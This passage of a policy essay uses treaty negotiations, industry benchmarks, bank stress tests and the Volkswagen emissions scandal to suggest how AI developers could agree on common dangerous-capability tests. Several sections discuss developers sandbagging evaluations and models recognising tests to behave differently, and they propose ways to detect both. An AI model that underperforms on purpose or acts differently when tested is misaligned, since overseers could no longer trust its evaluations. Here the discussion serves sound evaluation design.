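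Their disagreement could even make the agreement more attractive. A could promise to pay B $20 million if the trial finds danger, and B could promise to pay A $5 million if it doesn't. By their own forecasts, A would expect to gain $2.5 million from this bet (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20) and B would expect to gain $10 million (0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5). But the bet would give B a reason to hope that the trial finds danger, so it would be safe only if neither laboratory could influence the result.

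Real trials are often inconclusive, so the commitment has to cover that case too. If the threshold is a doubling of novices' success, the commitment might read as follows:

| What happens by 1 June | What the laboratories do |
|---|---|
| The trial rules out a doubling | Both release with their existing safeguards |
| The trial finds a doubling or can't rule one out | Both add strong safeguards before release |
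| A laboratory fails to supply its newest model | That laboratory adds strong safeguards and pays for another trial |

The second row makes the agreement more expensive for A, because a small trial might fail to clear a harmless model. If a harmless model had a 20% chance of not being cleared, A's expected cost would rise from $4 million to $11.2 million. A would then refuse to sign, because it expects to lose only $10 million with no new safeguards. B's cost would rise only to $27.2 million, so B would still want the agreement. A would accept a false alarm rate of up to about 17%, so B might offer to pay for a larger trial to bring the rate below that.

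As with choosing a common test, the laboratories should sign before either could have run the trial in private. They also need a trigger that comes before the harm, which a novice trial can provide. Safeguards triggered by a real attack would come too late.

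## How did negotiating states come to use the same data, models and scenarios?

Negotiating states came to share data and models mostly by helping to build them or by getting a real chance to question them. Governments managed this for seabed mining, acid rain and the detection of nuclear tests. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, failed in Vienna, where they argued for more than a decade about how many soldiers the Pact had in Central Europe. Climate researchers have supplied governments with common scenarios for decades, but many people misread the highest one.

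### A model of mines that didn't exist

In the 1970s, governments at the United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea were deciding who could mine the deep ocean floor. Parts of it are covered in manganese nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The governments planned an international authority that would license the mines and collect payments. Many developing countries wanted large payments, including some before mining began, while industrial countries wanted terms that would attract investors. Nobody had run a commercial seabed mine, so neither side could show how much a mining company could afford to pay.

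A team at MIT led by J. D. Nyhart built a computer model of a hypothetical mine. MIT Sea Grant (1978) called it a deterministic financial simulation, meaning the same inputs always produce the same result. It could calculate the mine's yearly cash flow and the return to its investors from metal prices, costs and a proposed schedule of payments.

The timing of a payment can matter as much as its size. Suppose a mining company needs to earn 18% a year on its money and has to pay a $60 million fee five years before it sells any metal. By the time sales begin, the fee has cost the company the equivalent of $137 million (60 × 1.18⁵). If the authority values early money at 10% a year, the fee is worth $97 million to it by then (60 × 1.10⁵). Both would gain by replacing the fee with a payment of $115 million when sales begin. Delegates who compared only the totals would probably miss this shared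 gain.

*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) argues that models can help negotiators see possible joint gains of this kind if the models appear independent and credible. Models can also help negotiators abandon entrenched positions, because changing position in response to a calculation doesn't look like conceding to an opponent. Sebenius had worked for the American delegation, so this is partly a participant's account.

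Delegates could study the model's assumptions in a 240-page report that MIT sold for $10. Quaker and Methodist groups also arranged meetings where delegates could question the MIT team. But the delegates didn't control the model, and it wasn't fully independent. *Toward Deep Ocean Mining in the Nineties* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1982), which covers a later version of the model, acknowledges funding from the US Commerce Department and the State Department's own Law of the Sea Office. For that version, the team spent many months working with American officials and their consultants to agree on a reasonable sequence of events for a first mine.

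The conference did agree on payments. Under the 1982 convention, a company could pay either a charge on the value of its metals or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. The profit share rose with the mine's rate of return, so governments could accept the terms without agreeing on future metal prices, as with the contingent agreements described earlier.

The United States then rejected the treaty. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) analyses both the financial agreement and its rejection, but Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) point out that it leaves out who would make the authority's rules. The American government objected to those rules, as well as to limits on production and the compulsory transfer of technology. A cost model could estimate how such provisions would affect a mine's profits, but it could not determine who ought to control the seabed. Sebenius warns that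 models may be irrelevant when the parties' basic values clash. In 1994, before anyone had mined commercially, governments dropped most of the detailed payment terms.

The International Seabed Authority, which the treaty created, has since returned to the same problem. International Seabed Authority (2019) describes a new MIT model for testing payment options, which treats a mine as commercially viable if it returns 17% to 18% a year. Other groups had built their own models by then. In a comparison published by the Authority, researchers collected the inputs to four of the models, built simplified copies that reproduced each one's results, and used the copies to find out what caused the differences. They concluded that the four models were quite similar. Rival AI developers could do the same with their risk forecasts. If replacing developer A's estimate of the number of attackers with developer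 B's moved A's forecast most of the way to B's, they would know that most of their disagreement came from that estimate.

### Acid rain and the RAINS model

Sulphur dioxide from one country's power stations can damage forests and lakes in another. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut either their sulphur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by 30% by 1993. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that they did this without an integrated model, one that combines emissions, damage and costs. An equal percentage cut is easy to understand, but it ignores where the sulphur lands.

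The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), based near Vienna with members from both sides of the Cold War, built the RAINS model to account for this. The model starts with each country's energy use and emissions, then applies a source-receptor matrix, a table of how much of each country's pollution falls on each region. It compares the total falling on a region with the critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly amount unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. It then searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that would meet a chosen target.

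Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units of sulphur, and each unit costs $1 million to remove. Half of A's sulphur lands on a sensitive forest, but only a tenth of B's does. If both cut emissions by 30%, they spend $60 million and spare the forest 18 units (15 from A and 3 from B). If A alone cuts 36 units, the forest gets the same relief for $36 million.

According to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (LRTAP)*, negotiators adopted this cost-effectiveness approach as a guiding rationale for the second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994. The protocol set a different limit for each country. For example, Germany was to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35%.

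Governments supplied much of the data on their own emissions, energy plans and vulnerable ecosystems, so they could see how the model represented them and object to errors. A 1995 version ran on an ordinary Windows computer. A country might still have exaggerated its costs to get a smaller emissions cut, but hiding emissions would have been harder because monitoring stations across Europe measured pollution independently.

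IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says that negotiators could not have reached their later agreement on several pollutants without such a model. IIASA has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the 1985 agreement shows that countries could cut sulphur without one. It seems less likely that they could have settled on dozens of different national limits without some shared calculation.

The model left open how much damage was acceptable and who should pay. Under the cheapest plan in the example, A pays for everything, and A could reasonably ask B to contribute. Governments also bargained over the final figures and dates. Britain, for instance, got until 2010 to reach a cut of 80%.

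### Rehearsing the detection of nuclear tests

A treaty banning all nuclear tests would need a way to detect secret underground explosions. Seismometers can pick up the vibrations, but they also record many earthquakes. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international monitoring system. Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries worked on it for 20 years, although governments didn't start negotiating the eventual treaty until 1994.

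An explosion or earthquake sends out fast and slow waves, and the delay between their arrivals at a station shows how far away it was. With distances from three stations, analysts can work out roughly where it happened. They then use its depth and the strengths of different kinds of waves to judge whether it was an explosion. If a country shares its full recordings and not only its analysts' measurements, other countries can repeat the analysis instead of having to trust those analysts.

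The group tested this in three trials, which Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, includes in a timeline of the system's development.

| Trial | What countries shared | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly measurements such as arrival times, sent over the weather services' telecommunications network | Countries could exchange data worldwide, but some links were unreliable and measurements alone were often not enough |
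| 1991 | Full recordings as well, sent to four experimental data centres in Australia, Sweden, the Soviet Union and the United States | The centres could handle recordings routinely, but reconciling four analyses was slow and laborious |
| From 1995 | Continuous recordings from a core group of stations, and recordings on request from others, sent to one centre in the United States | A simpler system could run every day, and it became the basis of the treaty's seismic network |

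Each trial therefore changed the design of the next. If governments had written the 1984 or 1991 design into a treaty, they might have been stuck with it. Participating also gave countries experience of running the system and a way to check one another's work. The Conference on Disarmament's report on one session about the 1991 trial lists American and Soviet experts among the participants, along with observers from non-member states.

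Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring to be the most developed of the four technologies planned for the treaty and credited this largely to the group's work. Ringdal had been the group's scientific secretary and may have favored its work, but the comparison is plausible because the group had spent two decades on seismic monitoring. For political reasons, governments had kept the group from working on the other three technologies, which detect radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air.

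The group's mandate also kept it from ruling on whether the system was good enough to verify a ban. This probably made cooperation easier, because a Soviet and an American scientist could agree on what a network would detect without agreeing on whether their governments should sign. It also meant technical progress couldn't produce a treaty by itself. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments didn't finish the treaty until 1996. It still hasn't entered into force, which UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes to political and institutional obstacles.

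### The soldiers nobody could agree on

From 1973 to 1989, NATO and Warsaw Pact countries met in Vienna to negotiate cuts to their armies in Central Europe. In November 1973, NATO said that the Pact had about 925,000 ground troops there and NATO had 777,000. For more than two years, the Pact refused to give any figures. In the summer of 1976, it said it had 805,000 ground troops there.

The difference of 120,000 mattered because NATO wanted both alliances to cut their forces to the same ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops each. The Pact accepted this in principle in 1978, so the count determined how many soldiers the Pact would have to withdraw.

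| | Starting number | Cut needed to reach 700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw Pact, by NATO's count | 925,000 | 225,000 |
| Warsaw Pact, by its own count | 805,000 | 105,000 |
| NATO, by its own count | 777,000 | 77,000 |

The Pact had to withdraw almost three times as many soldiers as NATO by NATO's count, but only 1.4 times as many by its own. If NATO accepted the Pact's count and it was wrong, the Pact could make all the promised cuts and still be 120,000 soldiers over the ceiling. If the Pact accepted NATO's count, it would be admitting that it had given a false one.

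Each side compiled its count alone. In a working paper, NATO (1975) classified its data on the Warsaw Pact as secret and put the data on its own troops under a separate, more restricted cover. NATO would have had trouble defending its count in detail without revealing how its intelligence services had made it. Western estimates were also changing. CIA (1974) raised the estimated number of tanks on the Pact's side of the area from 15,500 to 16,000 and planned to revise the figures every three months. The allies also disagreed among themselves. American delegates had instructions, now in CIA files, to reserve their position if a NATO conference voted for totals much higher than those agreed in June.

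The American government eventually considered setting the count aside. According to another CIA document, the president authorised a private approach to the Soviet Union to explore a trade in which the West would postpone agreement on the data and the Soviet Union would accept reductions the West could verify. NATO formally offered a similar trade in December 1985. The next year Dean, a former head of the American delegation, wrote in *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* that negotiators had resolved many other points and could make rapid progress once they got past the data dispute.

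They never reached an agreement, which suggests the count wasn't the only obstacle. Bluth used newly available archives to study the Pact's aims and found that it was trying to preserve its military advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. A long argument about numbers might have served those aims.

The successor talks began in March 1989 with another disagreement about numbers. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the two alliances' counts.

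| Tanks in Europe | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's count | 51,500 | 16,424 | 3.1 |
| Warsaw Pact's count | 59,470 | 30,690 | 1.9 |

The Pact reported having more tanks than NATO had estimated. Part of the discrepancy came from different counting rules, such as whether to include equipment in storage. American officials nevertheless told the Los Angeles Times that the Pact's figures were "in the right ballpark" (*East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*).

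Politics had changed too. The Soviet Union had announced that it would cut its army by 500,000 troops, and the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* quoted its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, as saying that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that limited each to 20,000 tanks and required each to declare what it had at every site and let the other inspect. Tanks are also easier to count than soldiers, who can move or change uniform.

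### How climate scenarios are made

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. It relies on projections from many research groups, which have to simulate the same future emissions so that researchers can compare their models. A volunteer group of researchers designs these emissions scenarios, and governments don't negotiate them.

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe how they made the newest set of scenarios. They met in Reading in June 2023, sent a draft to an advisory group of about 80 people, and opened a later draft to comments from other scientists and users. From September 2024, teams that model the economy and energy system turned the scenario descriptions into yearly emissions, ideally with several versions of each. The organisers then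 chose one version of each scenario, called the marker, for everyone to use. Climate modellers started running the scenarios in spring 2026.

The seven scenarios range from very low emissions to high, and none has a probability attached. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that estimating probabilities would require subjective judgements that researchers don't agree on. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, and they admit that judging plausibility is subjective too.

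### How a worst case became "business as usual"

An earlier scenario, RCP8.5, published in 2011, assumed that carbon dioxide emissions would triple by 2100 and coal use would grow fivefold. Its makers intended it as a worst case. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, explains that about nine in ten of the available scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning the most likely result of doing nothing more about climate change. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. A study of floods or crop failures under RCP8.5 could be a sound account of an extreme future and still mislead readers who took it as a forecast.

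In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the RCP8.5 scenario. Three years later, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged researchers to stop treating it as the most likely outcome. Van Vuuren and colleagues later called emissions as high as those in its successor, SSP5-8.5, implausible. The argument then became political in May 2026, when President Trump wrote that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Others argued that the scenario had never been plausible, so dropping it was not evidence of progress on emissions.

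Hausfather and colleagues think there is some truth in both the claim of progress and the criticism. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C below what RCP8.5 implied. They attribute roughly 0.7°C of this gap to progress in policy and technology, based on comparing current policies with the average of the old no-policy scenarios rather than the highest. The rest comes from using RCP8.5 as the baseline, which was a poor choice. The 0.7°C is a rough estimate because nobody can know exactly what would have happened without that progress.

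Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares the old set with the new one, using the same simple climate model for both.

| | Previous set | Newest set |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Warming by 2100 in the lowest scenario | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Carbon dioxide emitted from 2024 to 2100 in the highest scenario | About 7,600 billion tonnes | About 3,820 billion tonnes |
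| Last year of historical emissions data | 2015 | 2023 |
| Scenarios without any climate policy | Included | Dropped |

The new names are also plainer, since "High" describes the level of emissions and "SSP5-8.5" meant nothing to most readers. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual and assumes governments abandon existing policies. They also say that Medium, which freezes policies as they were in 2025, isn't necessarily the most likely future. Readers may well treat Medium as a forecast anyway, because it is in the middle and close to current policy.

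Outsiders had several chances to comment on the design, but checking the numbers was harder. Until the emissions data was publicly released on 1 September 2026, the terms of use allowed only work aimed at peer-reviewed publication. Pielke, a prominent critic of the old scenarios, quotes a ban on posting the data or analyses of it on social media or in the press. He therefore had to rely on the illustrative figures that accompanied the paper. Such a rule can stop people publicising unfinished data, but it also keeps critics from checking the numbers while the scenarios are attracting the most attention.

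The process took more than three years from the first meeting to the public release, which may be tolerable for a forecast that runs to 2100. But AI scenarios designed in June 2023 and published in September 2026 would have been out of date before anyone could use them, so developers would need a much faster process or scenarios they could update in parts.

### What separates the successes from the failure

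The table shows whether each case met five possible conditions for success. Success here means that the parties used the same input, whether or not their treaty did well afterwards.

| Condition | Seabed mining | Acid rain | Nuclear tests | Troop cuts | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties could question the input and see how it worked | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| No single party controlled it | Partly, since the US funded it | Yes | Yes | No, each side made its own | Yes |
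| Someone could check it against reality | No, there were no mines | Yes, by measuring pollution | Yes, by comparing recordings | No, there were no inspections | Only as the years pass |
| It didn't directly determine what each party had to do | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The parties wanted an agreement | On payments, yes | Mostly | Not until the 1990s | Doubtful | They didn't need one |

The chance to question the input fits the results best, because the parties had it to some degree in every case except the troop talks. Control by an outsider seems to help but may not be essential. Delegates used the seabed model even though one of the parties had paid for it, perhaps because they could read its assumptions and see its results for everyone's proposals.

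Checking data against reality matters most when a party supplies data about itself. The seabed model didn't need such checks because no country had private knowledge of a working mine. But governments knew how much sulphur their power stations burned and how many soldiers they had. Outsiders could measure the sulphur, but they couldn't count the soldiers in a way the Pact would accept. AI developers are much like those governments, because each knows far more about its own models than its rivals do.

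High stakes make an input harder to agree on, but not impossible. The count in Vienna decided the size of the cuts, but that alone doesn't explain the failure there. The RAINS calculations also pointed to different cuts for different countries, and delegates tested payment terms worth large sums on the seabed model. Low stakes don't guarantee that people will use an input properly, either. Nobody had to cut emissions because of RCP8.5, yet people misused it for years because its makers and users hadn't kept its purpose clear.

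Technical work on nuclear tests continued through years when no treaty was in sight, so it didn't require a desire for agreement. Turning that work into a treaty probably did, and the lack of such a desire may explain much of what went wrong in the Vienna troop talks. We can't separate these causes using five well-known cases, especially since the troop talks lacked all the conditions.

The 1990 treaty offers a little more evidence. When negotiations began, the alliances still disagreed by thousands about how many tanks each had, but they reached an agreement within two years. The Soviet Union now wanted a deal, and both sides would now accept inspections. With a fixed ceiling and inspectors to count the remaining tanks, they had less need to agree on the starting number. AI developers who can't agree on how capable their current models are might still agree on a limit and on who will measure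 the next ones.

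## How do competing companies and their regulators keep tests comparable?

Competitors keep a test comparable by agreeing on detailed rules and giving someone the power to enforce them. The rules need regular revision because companies have a reason to get better at the test itself when it affects their sales or costs. Computer makers have mostly policed one another since the late 1980s, while banks and carmakers answer to regulators.

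### Database companies write their own rules

In the mid-1980s, companies selling computers for processing bank transactions advertised speeds they had measured themselves. Many used a poorly defined test called TP1, which left out the network and the time customers spend at the machine. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others published a stricter test that required 95% of transactions to finish in less than a second. According to *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998), companies adopted this test, but nobody supervised its use and they often dropped the requirements that hurt their results.

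Eight companies formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988 to supervise benchmarking. Anyone who published a result on its first benchmark, TPC-A, also had to publish the testing data in a full disclosure report. Rivals soon complained about these reports, but the council had no procedure for deciding who was right until it created one in 1990 and 1991. Under that procedure, a technical board investigates each challenge, the members vote, and the council removes any result that breaks the rules in a major way.

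A misleading result could still stay public until somebody challenged it. In April 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. Shanley, who worked for the council, thinks Oracle had a point, because no rule yet covered such options. The council then banned "benchmark specials", features designed mainly to improve test results without helping real users. It never ruled on Oracle's option, but Oracle withdrew its results after the ban took effect.

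The council also began to require a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. The company running the test pays the auditor, but the rules bar the auditor from gaining anything else from the outcome.

Even when companies followed the rules, their results could exaggerate progress. The best TPC-A score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, a 111-fold increase. Shanley says computers hadn't improved that much. The first result was barely optimised, and companies later learned from one another how to run the test well. AI benchmark scores can similarly rise when developers get better at eliciting their models' abilities.

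### A real improvement that broke the test

The council's TPC-D benchmark, approved in 1994, timed complex questions about business data that users supposedly hadn't asked before. By 1999 several companies' databases could work out partial answers while loading the data, which left hardly any work for the timed part of the test. ESJ's *Materialized Views Bring Queries to New Heights* (1999) credits IBM with developing the technique. ESJ's *Microsoft Meets Oracle Challenge (Sort of)* (1999) reports that Oracle's time on one question fell from 1,315.5 seconds in April 1998 to 0.75 seconds in February 1999. That is about 1,750 times faster, on a machine whose processors ran only 19% faster.

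Microsoft, whose database couldn't use stored answers, objected that they didn't belong in a test of unforeseen questions. But the feature was useful to customers who ran the same reports every week, so the council couldn't dismiss it as a benchmark special. *TPC Benchmark Status March, 1999* (Shanley, 1999) explains that the council decided it was using TPC-D to represent two kinds of work at once. In April 1999 the council split the benchmark into TPC-R, for questions known in advance, and TPC-H, which restricted stored answers.

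The split only partly succeeded. Nambiar and Poess report in *The Making of TPC-DS* that TPC-R never attracted much attention and that the council retired it in 2006. TPC-H lasted, but companies knew its questions too and could still tune their software to them.

An AI test can also measure both how well a model does tasks it was trained on and how well it does unfamiliar ones. If a developer trains its model on many laboratory protocols, the model may help a novice follow one of them, but its score on those protocols would be weak evidence of how well it handles an unfamiliar problem. Testers could report familiar and unfamiliar tasks separately if they know what the developer used in training.

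### The compiler that knew the test

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) tests processors by timing how fast they run real programs. Its processor committee includes AMD, Intel, Nvidia and other rivals. Each tester chooses a compiler, the software that turns a program into instructions for the processor.

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to many results obtained with an Intel compiler, because it had ruled that the compiler used prior knowledge of one test program and its data to speed that program up. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) puts the number of results at well over 2,000, and TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* puts it at more than 2,600. SPEC stopped publishing new results that used the method but kept the old ones. One of these, for an xFusion server, is marked as kept "for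 historical reference" (SPEC, 2023).

The method affected one of the suite's ten programs. SPEC combines the ten results with a geometric mean, so doubling the speed of one program raises the overall score by about 7% (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07), a small gain that could still change the order of two close competitors. The xFusion result had been in use for about a year before the warning appeared, and an AI developer might have replaced its model by then.

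SPEC's rules for its 2026 suites give the committee clearer grounds for such decisions. A method is a benchmark special if, for example, it recognises a test program by name or depends on information that could only have come from the test. It is acceptable if it speeds up part of an independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off. If a method meets both conditions or neither, the committee must use its judgement. SPEC has no independent auditors and assumes that testers are honest, but it expects others to be able to buy the same equipment and reproduce the result.

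AI evaluators could use the same idea to check whether a change to a model carries over to new tasks. Suppose a developer tries to remove dangerous biology knowledge from its model, and the model's score on a published test falls from 60% to 30%. If its score on new questions of the same difficulty falls only from 60% to 57%, the change has mostly affected performance on the published test. SPEC's rules deal with scores that are too high, but this developer wants a low score, so evaluators would have to check for artificially low scores as well as artificially high ones.

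### Fixed methods and free methods

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. In its closed division, everyone uses an equivalent model and processes the data in the same way. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that the rules also limit which training settings companies can adjust, so that a company can't win just because it has the resources to try more of them. In the open division, companies can use other models and methods. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) warns that open entries are generally not comparable with closed ones or with each other.

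The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that AMD entered one video test in MLPerf's open division, which limits direct comparison.

This resembles the earlier suggestion that AI laboratories publish scores both with standard tools and with their best setup. But the best-setup score is likely to matter more for dangerous capabilities than for computer chips, because an attacker will use whatever works, whereas a buyer comparing chips wants everything else held equal.

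MLPerf also lets a company borrow a rival's settings for the same test after companies have submitted their training results. The company can then resubmit, with no other change to its hardware or software. Several companies improved their results this way in the first two rounds. AI laboratories could make borrowing compulsory. If a reference model scored higher with laboratory B's setup than with laboratory A's, A would have to rerun its new model with B's setup. That would make it harder for A to get a low score by putting little effort into the test.

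Rivals can also share a measure of loss. In one test listed in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results*, companies trained a version of GPT-3 until it reached a log-perplexity of 2.69 on a public dataset. The shared measure works because everyone uses the same text and an equivalent model, and the companies compete only on how quickly they reach the target. A pacing agreement would be harder to design because it would have to compare different models.

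Competitors enforce MLPerf's rules themselves. Each company that submits results has one vote on disputes, including disputes about its own entries. The organisers call this a "balance of interests", because the company's rivals vote too. The committee can overlook an error that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking. AI developers could similarly skip arguments about details that couldn't change whether a model crosses a threshold.

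The balance depends on companies wanting their rivals' exaggerated claims rejected. If every AI developer wanted low scores to avoid expensive safeguards, they might vote to excuse one another's weak testing. Voting would work better if each developer wanted its rivals' dangerous models found, or if some of the voters weren't developers.

### One recession for every bank

The US Federal Reserve tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It writes the scenario, collects data on each bank's loans and investments, and estimates the losses using its own models. The estimated fall in a bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold.

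The Federal Reserve Board (2026) tested 32 banks against a scenario in which unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. The board says the scenario isn't a forecast, so banks can use it without believing it will happen. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock. AI evaluators could similarly use a core scenario for every developer and add others for models with particular abilities, such as acting without supervision.

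For years the Fed published the scenario but kept the full details of its models secret, because it feared that banks would buy assets whose losses the models underestimated. Suppose the models predict losses of 2% on one kind of loan and 5% on another, but both would actually lose 6%. A bank that knew this could move $10 billion from the second kind to the first. Its estimated loss would fall from $500 million to $200 million, but its actual loss would still be $600 million. If many banks did this, they would also all be exposed to the same mistake.

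Banks complained that their capital requirements jumped from year to year for reasons they couldn't see. Goldman Sachs's capital buffer was due to rise from 5.5% to 6.4% in 2024, but the Fed reduced the new figure to 6.2% after the bank asked it to reconsider. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it planned to change the stress test because of developments in administrative law. The next day, several banking and business groups sued. They said they supported stress tests but that the law required the Fed to let the public comment on its models and scenarios.

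In April 2025 the Fed proposed averaging each bank's stress test results over two years. That October it published its models and proposed inviting comments on them and on the test scenarios. Governor Michael Barr voted against the October proposal, partly because banks could use the information to game the test. In February 2026 the board froze the existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could correct the models in response to comments before using them to set new buffers. It approved the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules include the two-year average and an annual opportunity to comment. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) says the changes will make the test more transparent and the capital requirements less volatile.

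Averaging reduces volatility, but it also delays the response to real danger. If a bank's estimated losses rise from 3% to 5% of its risk-weighted assets, the average rises only to 4% in the first year. That delay might be acceptable for a bank whose loans change slowly, but averaging would be a poor rule for AI developers, because if a model suddenly became able to help novices, its result would be averaged with that of its harmless predecessor.

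### Banks that rated the same loans

Many large banks also use their own models to calculate an everyday measure of safety, the capital ratio:

capital ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets count a risky loan for more than a safe one. A bank can therefore raise its capital ratio by rating its loans as safer, without raising any money. Outsiders can't tell from the ratios alone whether a bank has safer loans than its rivals or only a more optimistic model.

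In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks rated the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, companies and other banks. Because the loans were the same, differences in the ratings came from the banks' methods. The committee then calculated how these differences would affect a bank with a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the banks, the ratio would have changed by no more than one percentage point, but for the outliers it would have changed by as much as two points in either direction.

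| | Capital | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic model | $10 billion | $83 billion | 12% |
| Benchmark | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% |
| Most cautious model | $10 billion | $125 billion | 8% |

At the extremes, one bank would therefore treat the same assets as 50% riskier than another bank would. The banks mostly agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk but differed on how risky they were. Capital requirements and AI thresholds both depend on the level of risk, so two developers could agree that one model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either should trigger safeguards.

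The committee let banks keep using their own models, but in December 2017 it agreed that the total from a bank's own models can't be less than 72.5% of the total from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. If its model gives $80 billion, this floor has no effect. The committee also stopped banks from using their own models for some kinds of assets and restricted them for others.

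AI developers could run a similar exercise without sharing any models. An outside group could write a file of test results for an invented model, including its scores, the computing budget and the results of a novice trial. Each company would then decide whether that model crossed its own threshold. Because the companies would all have the same evidence, any disagreement would have to come from their thresholds or judgement. The exercise wouldn't reveal differences in how the companies run tests. Finding those would still require a real reference model.

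### Cars that passed only in the laboratory

Regulators used to measure car emissions almost entirely in laboratories, with the car on rollers. Europe's old test lasted about 20 minutes and specified the car's speed at every second. Carmakers could legally prepare for it, for instance by choosing favourable tyres and exploiting generous tolerances. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the gap between real and official carbon dioxide emissions grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015.

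Volkswagen went further and broke the law. Software in its diesel cars used clues such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise an official test, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. The company put this software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The same research group had commissioned road tests of three diesel cars in the United States, without suspecting Volkswagen in particular. Engineers at West Virginia University drove the cars with portable measuring equipment and published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or the driving. American regulators investigated,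 and Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015.

From 2017, Europe phased in a longer laboratory test and added one on the road.

| | Old laboratory test | New laboratory test | Road test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23 km | Varies |
| What the carmaker knows beforehand | The exact speed at every second | The exact speed at every second | Limits on the route, weather and driving style |

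Regulators accepted less precise tests in return for more realistic ones. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, so a diesel with a limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168. Regulators later lowered the multiple to 1.43, which still allowed for errors in the portable equipment.

AI evaluators can adapt the comparison between laboratory and road by giving a model the same task twice, once in a setting that looks like a test and once in one that looks like ordinary use. A large difference in behaviour would suggest that the model recognises tests, even if nobody trained it to do so. This method suits programming and office work much better than weapon-making, because evaluators can safely watch models do the actual work. The engineers could measure the pollutant itself, but a biology evaluation has to use harmless substitutes, so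 a model that behaves the same in both settings might still be dangerous.

### Published tests or secret ones

Companies need to know enough about a test to plan for it and spot its mistakes, but not so much that they can prepare for the exact questions. In 2026, the Fed partly achieved this through timing. It tested banks on data from the third quarter of 2025, which ended before the Fed proposed the scenario in October. The banks could comment on the scenario but couldn't rearrange the loans it would apply to. MLPerf does something similar when it tests how fast computers run trained models. The method is public, but companies get the random numbers that determine the exact sequence of requests only a week before results are due.

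AI evaluators could publish the test method and threshold early, have the developer hand over a fixed version of its model, and only then choose the questions. An outside group would have to write the questions, because a developer that wrote them would know the answers.

The group could publish each set of questions after use, write new ones for the next round, and compare scores on the two sets to check whether models had been prepared for the published one. Suppose a new model scores 80% on last year's published questions and 65% on fresh ones. If a reference model that predates both sets scores 50% on each, the sets are about equally hard, and the new model probably benefited from training on the old questions or similar ones.

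Secrecy does more to prevent gaming in AI tests than in bank tests, because an AI model can easily memorise thousands of published answers, while a bank has to buy and sell real assets to exploit a test's published model. Detailed questions about weapons could also help an attacker, so evaluators might never be able to publish some of them. But outsiders can't correct questions they can't see. People found the errors in MMLU's questions because that test was public.

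### Fixed rules or frequent revision

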